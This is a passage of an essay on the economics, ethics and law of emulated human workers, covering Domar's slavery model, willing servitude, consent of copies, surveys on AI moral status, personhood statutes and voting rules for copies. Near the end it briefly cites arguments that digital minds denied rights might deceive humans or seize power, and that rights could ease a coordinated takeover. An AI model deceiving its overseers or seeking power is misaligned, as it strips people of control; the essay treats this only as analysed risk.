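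Domar puts this as an inequality. Suppose a free worker produces *P<sub>f</sub>* and earns *W<sub>f</sub>*, while a slave produces *P<sub>s</sub>* and costs *W<sub>s</sub>* to keep. The owner makes *P<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>f</sub>* from the first and *P<sub>s</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>* from the second. He will free his slaves only if

*P<sub>f</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > W<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>*,

which means that the extra output of a free worker must be worth more than her extra pay.

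For example, an emulated clerk might cost $10 a year to run. Employers compete for free clerks, who therefore earn the full value of their work, and enslaved clerks produce 20 percent less than free ones. While clerks are scarce, a free clerk produces and earns $100 a year. A slave produces $80 and costs $10, so her owner makes $70. If he freed her and then hired her, she would produce $20 more but he would pay $90 more, so he keeps her enslaved.

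Firms then copy clerks until a year of a free clerk's work sells for only $11. The slave's work is now worth $8.80, but she still costs $10 to run, so her owner loses $1.20 a year even if he spends nothing on guards. A free clerk would produce $2.20 more for $1 more in pay, so he has no reason to own slaves.

The conclusion depends on how close wages are to the cost of running a worker. If free workers earn the full value of what they produce, a slave makes money for her owner when her output is worth more than it costs to run her. The table shows how productive she must be to cover that cost, again excluding the cost of guards.

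| Free worker's wage | Output at which a slave breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10 times the running cost | 10 percent of a free worker's |
| 4 times | 25 percent |
| 1.5 times | 67 percent |
| 1.01 times | 99 percent |

A reviewer of Hanson's book asked whether he meant that wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. Hanson estimated that almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the running cost, which is consistent with either. If wages were four times the running cost, a slave who did a third of a free worker's work would still be profitable.

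Low wages also give no protection if Caplan is right that fear makes people work harder. If free clerks earned $11, an enslaved clerk who did 20 percent more work would produce $13.20, and her owner would make $3.20 on every $10 he spent. Few firms in a competitive market could ignore that profit. So Domar's argument helps Hanson only if slaves work worse than free people, and Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether they do.

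If slaves and free workers differ little in productivity, other considerations could decide which are used. A reader of Overcoming Bias observed that when goods made by slaves and by free workers cost almost the same, a slight preference among customers or a minor legal obstacle is enough for free labour to prevail. In the published version of *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), however, Domar notes that owners in a crowded country may keep slaves for prestige, or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man.

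Domar's model predicts when owners would want slaves, but whether they get them also depends on the government. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* says that his hypothesis seems to conflict with European history. The Black Death made workers scarce in England, which by his reasoning should have given landowners a reason to bring back serfdom, but serfdom did not return. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use there and suggested that the landowners were too divided to press the government for serfdom.

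### A conflict between higher pay and freedom

Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* that a minimum wage or limits on copying, which many people who worry about emulations want, could encourage slavery. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, criminals will be tempted to copy workers against their will and torture them on secret computers. To catch these criminals, inspectors might have to search every object that could contain a computer. Hanson thinks it would be safer to let wages fall until hidden slaves were hardly worth having.

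Higher wages would answer the welfare objection, but they would also make enslaving workers more profitable. Domar made a similar remark about slaves in crowded countries, who "become free provided they stay poor". Hanson has identified a real drawback of high wages, but it does not follow that low wages are better. A law that raised the pay of a trillion workers might be worth having even if it tempted criminals to enslave a million, and the government could spend some of the new wealth on catching the criminals.

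Poverty also protects workers only from being owned. Hanson himself writes that the harder it is for a worker to change jobs, the more her position resembles slavery. An emulated clerk who has no savings and will stop running if she misses one hardware payment is legally free, but she will find it very hard to say no to her manager.

### How common slavery has been

As historical support, Hanson writes that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. The figure for the South is wrong. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected it to at least 25 percent in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina. According to The American Prospect, slaves made up 57.2 percent of South Carolina's population and 55.1 percent of Mississippi's in the 1860 census. Slaves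 did make up less than a tenth of the South's population in 1680, but Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* puts the share at a third by 1790.

The correction weakens Hanson's claim that slaves were usually a minority, since they were most of the population in two American states. It does not affect his separate remark that ancient society never came close to what Caplan predicts. Hansen also objects to Hanson's suggestion that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern owners did not turn slaves into debtors. The South had well-developed credit markets, and owners used them to buy more slaves. (Hanson had thought it more plausible that complete control simply produced more on plantations.)

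Even accurate figures for the share of people enslaved in the past would be a poor guide to emulations. Armies had to capture slaves and traders had to transport them, and Hanson thinks that through most of history it cost too much to raise them from birth. Anyone who controlled one emulation could make a million copies of it within hours. Hanson accepts that the supply of slaves would matter far less in his scenario, so the share of emulations enslaved would depend on what the law allowed and what employers wanted.

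### Workers who want to serve

Employers might prefer workers who needed neither threats nor much pay. A commenter on Caplan's post asked why nobody would copy people who enjoyed servitude. Another answered that slavery is involuntary by definition, so nobody can enjoy it. The second commenter confuses a legal position with a state of mind. A gardener is a slave if the law lets an owner sell her, forbid her to leave and keep everything she earns, even if she enjoys the work.

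The philosopher Steve Petersen defended making willing servants in papers from 2007 and 2011. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes his thought experiment about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification. Petersen argues that it is permissible to order someone who wants above all else to serve us. People don't choose their deepest desires either. A father's love for his children comes from evolution and his upbringing, but it is still his own, and a servant's love of doing laundry could be hers in the same way. She also could not easily complain that her maker should have given her other ambitions, because a person with very different desires might have been somebody else.

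Petersen's defence is a good answer to the worry that the servant is secretly miserable, but it fits emulations less well because an emulation has a past. Suppose a woman wakes from her scan wanting to paint and to see her sister, and engineers then adjust her mind until she wants only to prune roses. Unlike the Person-o-matic's customers, they have taken something from a person who already existed. The defence works better if an employer finds someone who has always loved gardening and copies her unchanged.

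Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raised a different objection in 2020, using the example of an imaginary conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its designers have made it long to dive into the sun and send back data as it dies. It knows they gave it this desire, and is delighted. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect, and it is wrong to create a being that values itself so little. They also think such a being should have the chance to examine its values and change them.

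An emulated clerk who happily accepts deletion after an afternoon of sorting receipts looks a lot like a Sun Probe on a trivial mission. But if Hanson is right that a short-lived copy is only an episode in a longer life, a self-respecting person might accept deletion too.

Bartek Chomanski's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) criticizes the character of people who make artificial servants. He concedes that creating such servants might do more good than harm, and that they could be fully autonomous on some accounts of autonomy. But he argues that their makers would still show an attitude like the vice of manipulativeness, because they shape another person's will to suit themselves. This criticism applies even if the servant is happy and has no complaint. It applies most strongly to the engineers who rewrote the painter. An employer who hires a lifelong gardener has manipulated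 nobody, but one who scans ten thousand people to find the one who never refuses an order has a similar attitude to other people's wills.

Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. An obvious objection, made by Petersen, is that evolution designed human desires and nobody calls this a violation. But a designer, unlike evolution, gives the servant desires that serve the designer's own plans. People can also reject the values they got from their genes and parents, as when a soldier's son becomes a pacifist, while a well-designed servant might never be able to.

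Selecting a willing person avoids this problem only at the start. The lifelong gardener came to love roses in the ordinary way, but after ten years she may grow bored and wonder about other kinds of life. Her owner can then delete her and start again from the original scan. He can do this a hundred times and still have a devoted gardener without altering a single neuron, because he deletes every version of her that begins to change her mind.

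The freedom to leave matters more than how the worker came to love her job. A nurse who devotes her life to her patients is not their slave, because she can resign. If an owner can forbid a gardener to resign, a relational egalitarian would say that she is subordinate to him, even if she never wants to leave.

### Whether the original's consent binds the copies

Employers might say that their workers descend from people who agreed to be scanned. Hanson expects the first emulations to come from well-paid volunteers at the height of their careers, in a world that still forbids slavery. Those people would be agreeing to work as free emulations, so their consent would not permit anyone to own their copies. He expects that firms will later scan the most promising young children, in a process that destroys their brains. A child cannot consent to that, and a parent can usually consent to surgery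 on a child's behalf only because the child needs it.

The case is harder when a surgeon signs a contract knowing that a company will own her copies. Her first copy wakes up remembering that she signed and agreeing with every clause, so the signature is better evidence of what the copy wants than a parent's signature could be of what a child wants. But the copy may change her mind a year later, and then it matters whether she is the same person who signed.

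If the copy is a separate person, the surgeon signed away somebody else's freedom, which she had no right to do. If the copy is the same person, she consented for herself, but people can normally withdraw consent. A patient who is awake can tell a doctor to stop. An employee who walks out may owe her employer money, but courts generally will not order her to keep working. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery. On either view, then, the contract does not entitle the company to keep the copy against her will.

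Speed further weakens the company's position. A contract for one calendar year would bind an emulation running at the typical speed for a thousand years of her life, and few people would hold a woman to something she signed that long ago.

The original's consent could still create smaller obligations. It might be fair for a copy to repay part of the cost of creating her, as graduates repay student loans, if she could choose her own work and the debt had a limit. Without a limit, the debt could become a way to own her. Hanson estimates that about 0.3 percent of the world's people are slaves today and says most of them are in debt bondage.

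The surgeon might agree in advance to become a willing servant, but Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify this kind of treatment. They discuss Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then trains to be useful. The company would need Emma's agreement before it started to shape her mind, but at that point she can't agree to anything. Later she may agree only because the company has shaped her to. An emulation with a single original avoids the first difficulty, since the surgeon can agree or refuse before anyone has shaped her mind.

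Bradley and Saad point out that consent must be informed, and that doctors need much stronger evidence of it from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from someone who wants routine treatment. The surgeon who agrees to be altered so that she cares only about work would be giving up nearly all her interests for a company's benefit, without knowing what such a life is like. If she says afterwards that she is glad she agreed, that will be very weak evidence that she gave informed consent, because the engineers could have made anyone say it.

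### Wrongs that do not require suffering

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma, though they do not claim her treatment would be typical. Most of these wrongs could happen to a cheerful worker, so the list helps separate the welfare objection from the subordination objection.

| Possible wrong | What the company does | Must Emma suffer? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own use, foreseeing that it will harm her | No, but suffering makes it worse |
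| Destruction | Deletes versions of her that it does not want | No |
| Infliction of suffering | Puts her through pain, fear and grief | Yes |
| Deception | Misleads her about where she is and what is happening to her | No |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals that it dislikes | No |
| Surveillance | Watches her thoughts without her agreement | No |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without fair pay or free consent | No |
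| Confinement | Stops her from leaving | No |
| Stunting | Holds back her abilities for other people's benefit | No |
| Disenfranchisement | Denies her votes, property and contracts | No |

Some of these wrongs could make her happier. The company finds that Emma does many office tasks best when she falsely believes that she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday, and she enjoys believing it. A hedonist would say that this lie does her no harm unless it reduces her pleasure later. Anyone who would object to being deceived like this, however pleasantly, has to reject hedonism or find something wrong with the lie besides its effect on her welfare.

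The company might try to make up for its treatment of Emma by giving her a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that he can't justify punching a colleague by saying he once helped her get a pay rise. She may be better off overall for having known him, but he has still wronged her. They add that a benefit to one person does not compensate another. If the company deletes one copy of Emma and gives the next a long retirement, the deleted copy gets nothing, unless the two copies are the same person.

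Bradley and Saad also doubt that companies would pay to give emulated workers much pleasure. Most shoppers choose cheap meat over meat from animals that lived well, and customers might choose cheap emulated labour for the same reason. A company could reply that if it treated Emma better, less scrupulous rivals would overtake it and treat their emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that every company can use this excuse, and that using it helps create the race the companies complain about.

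The list does not rule out all willing service. A firm could copy a man who has always loved being a butler, tell the copy the truth about his situation, pay him fairly and let him resign, vote and change his mind. If the firm never deleted him or restored an earlier version to silence his doubts, it would be hard to find any of the ten wrongs in his treatment. The enslaved gardener may be just as happy, but her owner confines her, takes her earnings and denies her a vote.

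## How emulated people would be regarded and treated in law

Emulated workers, even contented ones, could resign, sue or keep their wages only if they had the legal right to do so. In 2016 Bryan Caplan predicted that most people would not see emulations as human, and "so neither would their legal systems". He thinks empathy exists mainly to encourage humans to cooperate with one another, so people feel only mild sympathy for other mammals and would feel little for software.

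The same explanation could support the opposite prediction, because if empathy helps people cooperate, an emulated colleague who returns favours should arouse more of it than a cow does. One reader replied to Caplan that emulations would "almost certainly be viewed as human", both morally and legally. Another agreed with Caplan that people would not see emulations as human, but thought people would feel empathy for them anyway.

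### The bet that nobody took

In July 2017 Robin Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on a related question, in response to a 2007 study in *Science* by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. The researchers had asked people to compare thirteen characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot, and to judge, for example, which was more able to feel pain. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the answers. The researchers called them *Experience*, which covers capacities such as pain, fear and pleasure, and *Agency*, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control. Experience explained 88 percent of the variation and Agency 8 percent, according to Caplan's discussion of the results in Econlib (2017). The robot scored almost zero on Experience, lower than the dead woman.

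Hanson thought people rated the robot low because it did not act like something with pains and desires, whereas an emulation would. He bet that if the survey included robot characters like those in *Westworld* and *Battlestar Galactica*, people would see them as creatures to avoid hurting.

Caplan declined, explaining on Econlib that he put little weight on any one paper about such a strange topic. He also thought that survey answers calling emulations human would predict little about how people treated them, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. Instead, he offered to bet that no country with more than ten million people would give an AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay him immediately, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either prediction failed while both men were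 alive.

Caplan later offered to bet up to $500 that an emulation added to the original study would score below 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale for Experience. A fetus had scored about 0.5. Hanson didn't like this bet either, and they never agreed on terms.

Hanson and Caplan could both have won the bets they proposed, because Hanson's was about sympathy and Caplan's main ones were about law. Even if everyone hated to see an emulation in pain, the law might still let her employer forbid her to resign.

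The study is also weak evidence about emulations. People compared the characters with one another, so the robot's score means it ranked near the bottom of the thirteen, not that everyone thought it felt nothing. The robot was Kismet, a mechanical head with movable ears and eyebrows that could babble but not converse, whereas an emulated accountant could describe her childhood.

Television characters are a poor guide to how people would treat emulations, too. A reader pointed out that in both of Hanson's examples, other characters change their attitude when they discover that someone is a machine. But another reader expected that even people who insisted emulations were just programs would start treating one as human after a little time with it. Researchers could test this by having participants work with someone over video for a week and then telling half of them that their colleague was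 software.

### Surveys about copies of human brains

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, questioned 1,232 US adults in late 2021 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it has since repeated. The survey's questions about "robots/AIs" cover virtual copies of human brains.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that when participants rated their moral concern for eleven kinds of AI, "exact digital copies of human brains" received the most, averaging 3.43 out of 5. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that the difference between brain copies and every other kind was statistically significant in the 2023 wave, which had 1,169 participants. But the kind of AI explained only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

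The same participants also rated how connected each kind of AI was to humans. Ratings for brain copies did not differ significantly from those for language programs, personal assistants, video game characters or human-like companion robots. This gives some support to Caplan's prediction that most people would not see emulations as human. People can believe that a copied brain deserves kindness without feeling closer to it than to a phone assistant. However, participants may have taken "connected" to mean how much people interact with a technology, and nobody has ever interacted with a copied brain.

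In a 2024 experiment by Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, 1,163 participants judged how wrong it would be to harm AIs with various combinations of features. Human-like bodies and social traits, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, had some of the largest effects. An emulated surgeon with a robotic body and a warm manner might therefore attract more concern than an emulated clerk on a server, though both have human minds.

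In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) surveyed 1,099 US adults and found general opposition to mind uploading, another name for making emulations. People who oppose the technology wouldn't necessarily mistreat an emulation who already existed.

### Sympathy without rights

In the 2021 survey, 75 percent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48 percent agreed that they "deserve to be included in the moral circle". Support for legal rights is lower, at 37.7 percent, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* These questions assume that the AIs can feel, so doubt about machine consciousness probably does not explain most of the drop. Many people seem to think that a being can deserve respect without deserving rights.

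People can believe that a being suffers and still give it few legal rights, as they do with farm animals. Nearly everyone believes that pigs feel pain, and most countries have some law against cruelty to them, but slaughtering them is still generally legal. Pauketat and colleagues warn that people might similarly acknowledge AIs' feelings and still leave them without the protection they need. The law also gives rights to companies, which can own land and sue their neighbours, though nobody thinks they can feel pain.

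Most people doubt that an AI could ever feel anything, or are unsure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,099 US adults in late 2024, in which 35 percent thought sentient AI was possible, 25 percent thought it wasn't and 40 percent were not sure. Two-thirds supported a ban on developing sentient AI. They might have done so to protect humans or to spare the AIs, so we can infer little about sympathy from that figure alone.

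Pauketat and colleagues asked the same questions of 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website many academics use to find participants. Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AIs, averaging 2.51 compared with 2.94 in the representative sample. Studies that rely on Prolific may therefore underestimate public sympathy for digital minds.

In the 2023 survey on AI safety, people who felt more threatened by AI tended to care less about how it is treated and to be less supportive of a bill of rights for sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. If feeling threatened does reduce support for rights, emulations might lose public sympathy as they overtook biological humans.

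They also asked whether AIs should be subservient to humans. Agreement was not clearly related to concern for AIs' treatment. Many people who want AIs treated kindly also seem to want them to serve, which is the attitude the subordination objection is directed at.

None of these results shows how people would vote on whether an emulated woman should keep her house or be able to quit her job. A person might oppose legal rights for "robots/AIs" in general but demand them for his own emulated mother, and still feel nothing for the forty thousand copies of her that a company runs in its call centres.

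How people react will also depend on what employers let emulations say. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that companies will build AI companions that seem to have feelings because customers want them, but that companies also benefit if their AIs express a preference for servitude or deny having morally important feelings. An employer could likewise run emulated companions who speak movingly about their inner lives and emulated clerks who tell every caller that they are only software. Hanson expects emulations to win people over, but this assumes that emulations are free to argue their own case.

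### What present law would make of an emulation

Legislators will probably write the first laws about digital minds with AI systems in mind rather than emulated people. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The paper counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. If emulations arrive decades later, those laws will already be in force.

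Some governments have considered giving machines legal status. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, note that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons". The purpose was to make robots liable for damage they caused, not to protect them. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia, also in 2017. This brought good publicity, but it isn't evidence that Saudi officials thought the robot had interests.

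Several American states have taken the opposite approach. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water. Neither law mentions emulation. An emulated woman's lawyer could argue that artificial intelligence means a mind that engineers designed, whereas hers developed in a human brain and engineers only copied it. The state would answer that she is a program and that, in any case, the computer running her is an inanimate object. A court would probably side with the state, at least at first.

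A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in 2025 would declare all AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. It defines AI as software or machinery that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning, and produce outputs by computation. An emulated woman would almost certainly fall under this definition, because she learns and runs on a computer. Her lawyer could argue that she really learns rather than simulating it, but the definition covers computational methods of every kind. If the bill became law, proving that she was in pain would not exempt her.

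The US Constitution overrides state law, but it might not protect an emulation. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery in the United States but doesn't define who can be a slave. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a suit claiming that SeaWorld was holding five orcas as slaves, ruling that the amendment protects only persons. An emulation has a much stronger claim to be a person than an orca does, since she can explain to the judge what slavery is and why she objects to it. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States". An emulation who remembers growing up in Ohio could claim to have been born in the country, but the state could argue that the childhood she remembers was someone else's.

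She might lose her property before any of these cases reached a court. If the scan takes place after death, a doctor will have signed a death certificate for the original. Her will takes effect, her marriage ends and her house goes to her children. She could have left money to a trust with instructions to run her emulation, but then the trustees would control the money and she would depend on them for her existence.

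### Property, debts and crimes among copies

Suppose a court rules that emulations are persons who can own things. An emulated architect with $10,000 in savings then makes 999 copies of herself. If all thousand kept the full balance, they would have created almost $10 million from nothing, so the law would have to divide the money, perhaps giving each of them $10. It would also have to divide her debts, or people could escape their creditors by copying themselves and deleting the copy who owed the money.

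Guilt is harder to divide among copies than money. If an emulated architect stole from a client and then made herself into a thousand identical copies, all of them would remember the theft. A court could punish only the original, but it couldn't identify her by examining the software. It could punish all thousand, but that would impose a thousand sentences for one crime, and if it punished none, any emulated thief could escape punishment by making a copy.

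A sensible law might require an emulated person to record in advance how her copies will share her assets and debts. But this works only if she decides when she is copied. If her employer can copy her without asking, he can also reduce each copy's share of her savings to almost nothing.

### A million people with a billion votes

Voting is the hardest case. Suppose a country has 200 million biological voters and one million emulated ones, so the emulations have about 0.5 percent of the vote. Each emulation then makes 999 copies, and each copy is legally a person with a vote. The billion emulated voters now have 83 percent of the vote, though the copies mostly agree with the emulations they came from. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this rule "one AI instance, one vote" and warns that it would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

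Buying an election this way could be cheap. If an emulation costs $100 a year to run at human speed, running 999 million extra copies for the hour they need to vote would cost about $11 million. Even with a secret ballot, an employer could find out how the copies would vote before paying for them. He could run one copy through a mock election, delete her if he disliked her choice and try someone else.

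Even counting the voters could be difficult. Shiller points out that digital individuals need not be tied to particular hardware, and that one model on a cluster of chips might serve as virtual friends to a hundred people. He counts these friends as a hundred individuals from the users' point of view. Election officials would need a counting rule that a determined candidate could not exploit.

The table compares several possible rules, using the same million emulated people. The limit on copying allows each of them one copy.

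| Rule | Emulated share of the vote | Standing of emulations | Standing of biological humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per emulation | 83 percent | Equal as individuals | Equal as individuals, but easily outvoted |
| One vote per original | 0.5 percent | Copies share a vote | Each keeps a whole vote |
| Limit on copying | 1 percent | Equal, but less free to multiply | Equal, and safe from sudden outvoting |
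| Separate chambers | A veto | Equal as a group | Equal as a group |
| Rights without votes | None | Protected but subordinate | In sole control of the law |

**One vote per original**, shared among all the copies, fits the idea that nobody should gain power by copying herself. It seems fair soon after the copying. Twenty years later, one copy may be a conservative judge and another a radical union leader, and they would still have to share a vote. If there were a thousand copies, each could cast a thousandth of a vote, but a biological neighbour's vote would then count a thousand times as much as any of theirs.

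Giving each original one vote to share with its copies would in practice disenfranchise almost the entire workforce in Hanson's scenario, even though every original would formally have an equal vote. If a trillion emulations descend from a thousand originals, they would have a thousand votes between them, against perhaps ten billion for biological humans.

A waiting period might help, with each copy getting her own vote after eighteen years, as a child does. But the law would have to specify whether to count calendar years or years of the copy's own experience. At the typical speed in Hanson's scenario, a copy would experience 18,000 years in eighteen calendar years, and would experience eighteen years in less than a week.

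**Limiting copies** would let everyone have a whole vote instead of a fraction of one. It would restrict emulations more than biological humans, who may have as many children as they like, though copying is much faster than having children. It would also remove most of what makes emulated labour cheap, giving employers a strong reason to break the law. When inspectors found an illegal copy, they would have to decide whether she could vote. Refusing would punish her for her employer's crime, but allowing it would let anyone willing to pay the fine buy votes by making illegal copies.

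**Separate chambers** for biological humans and emulations would protect each group from being outvoted by the other if every law had to pass both. The US Senate protects small states in a similar way, giving Wyoming as many senators as California. But within their own chamber, the emulations who copied themselves most would still win, so this also needs one of the other rules. A veto also favours existing law. If emulations start out owning nothing, a biological chamber could keep it that way forever by refusing to change the law. Separating voters by type can also place one group above another. From 1984, South Africa had separate chambers for white, "Coloured" and Indian voters, with the white government firmly in control and no chamber for the Black majority.

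**Rights without votes** would give emulations a position like that of foreign residents, who can sue and own homes but not choose the government. But most foreign residents can vote in another country or eventually become citizens. An emulation would have no other country, and the voters who gave her rights could take them back whenever they became burdensome. Relational egalitarians, who believe people should relate to one another as equals, would object to voters having this power even if they never used it.

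Perhaps the least bad arrangement would combine these rules. New copies could share a vote until they had lived separate lives for some time, and the law could limit how many new voters anyone could create between elections. Officials would still have to decide how different two lives must be to count separately, and they would face pressure from every party that expected to gain or lose from their decision.

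### Rights and the transfer of power

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several rights for digital people but do not settle on a list. The most basic are the option to be turned off and a right against torture, especially torture for blackmail, as when a kidnapper threatens to hurt a copy of someone's daughter. Economic rights could include receiving wages, holding property, making contracts and suing humans who harm them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that digital beings with real moral standing seem to deserve political representation, despite the problem with votes.

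An emulation's right to be turned off would mean little if her employer kept a backup and restarted it the next morning. The right would have to cover every stored copy she wanted deleted, but some of her other copies might want to go on living.

Prudence, as well as fairness to digital people, is a reason to grant such rights. A digital person who can earn money and pursue her goals openly has less reason to deceive humans or try to seize power. Some slaves rebelled because no court would hear them. However, this argument gives no reason to protect the docile clerks whom Caplan expects employers to choose, because they would never rebel however badly anyone treated them.

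MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that giving digital minds rights could transfer power to them from humans. More freedom might speed up a gradual loss of human influence, or make a coordinated takeover much easier, because the digital minds would start from a stronger position. If emulated managers could own companies and work a thousand times faster than their biological competitors, they might come to control most of the economy, even without voting.

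A cautious government might therefore begin with the rights that transfer the least power. It could ban the torture of emulations and require their consent before anyone copies them, since neither protection gives them a means of ruling anyone. The rights to own property and vote could wait until biological humans had secured their own position.

But it is hard to protect workers properly without giving them some economic power. An emulated clerk who cannot own savings or sign a contract with another employer cannot pay for her hardware after she resigns. A genuine right to quit therefore requires either some property rights or a public fund that keeps unemployed emulations running. The fund would transfer less power to workers than property rights would, but it would leave them dependent on the voters who paid for it.

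Competition between countries makes even modest protection hard to maintain. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that countries that legally protect digital beings could fall behind those that don't, and then weaken their laws to keep up. If one country required employers to get consent for every copy and its neighbour did not, firms could move a whole workforce across the border overnight by sending files. The first country could refuse to buy the neighbour's services, as some countries ban imports made with forced labour, but it could not easily tell whether a free or an enslaved accountant had prepared a tax return, for example.
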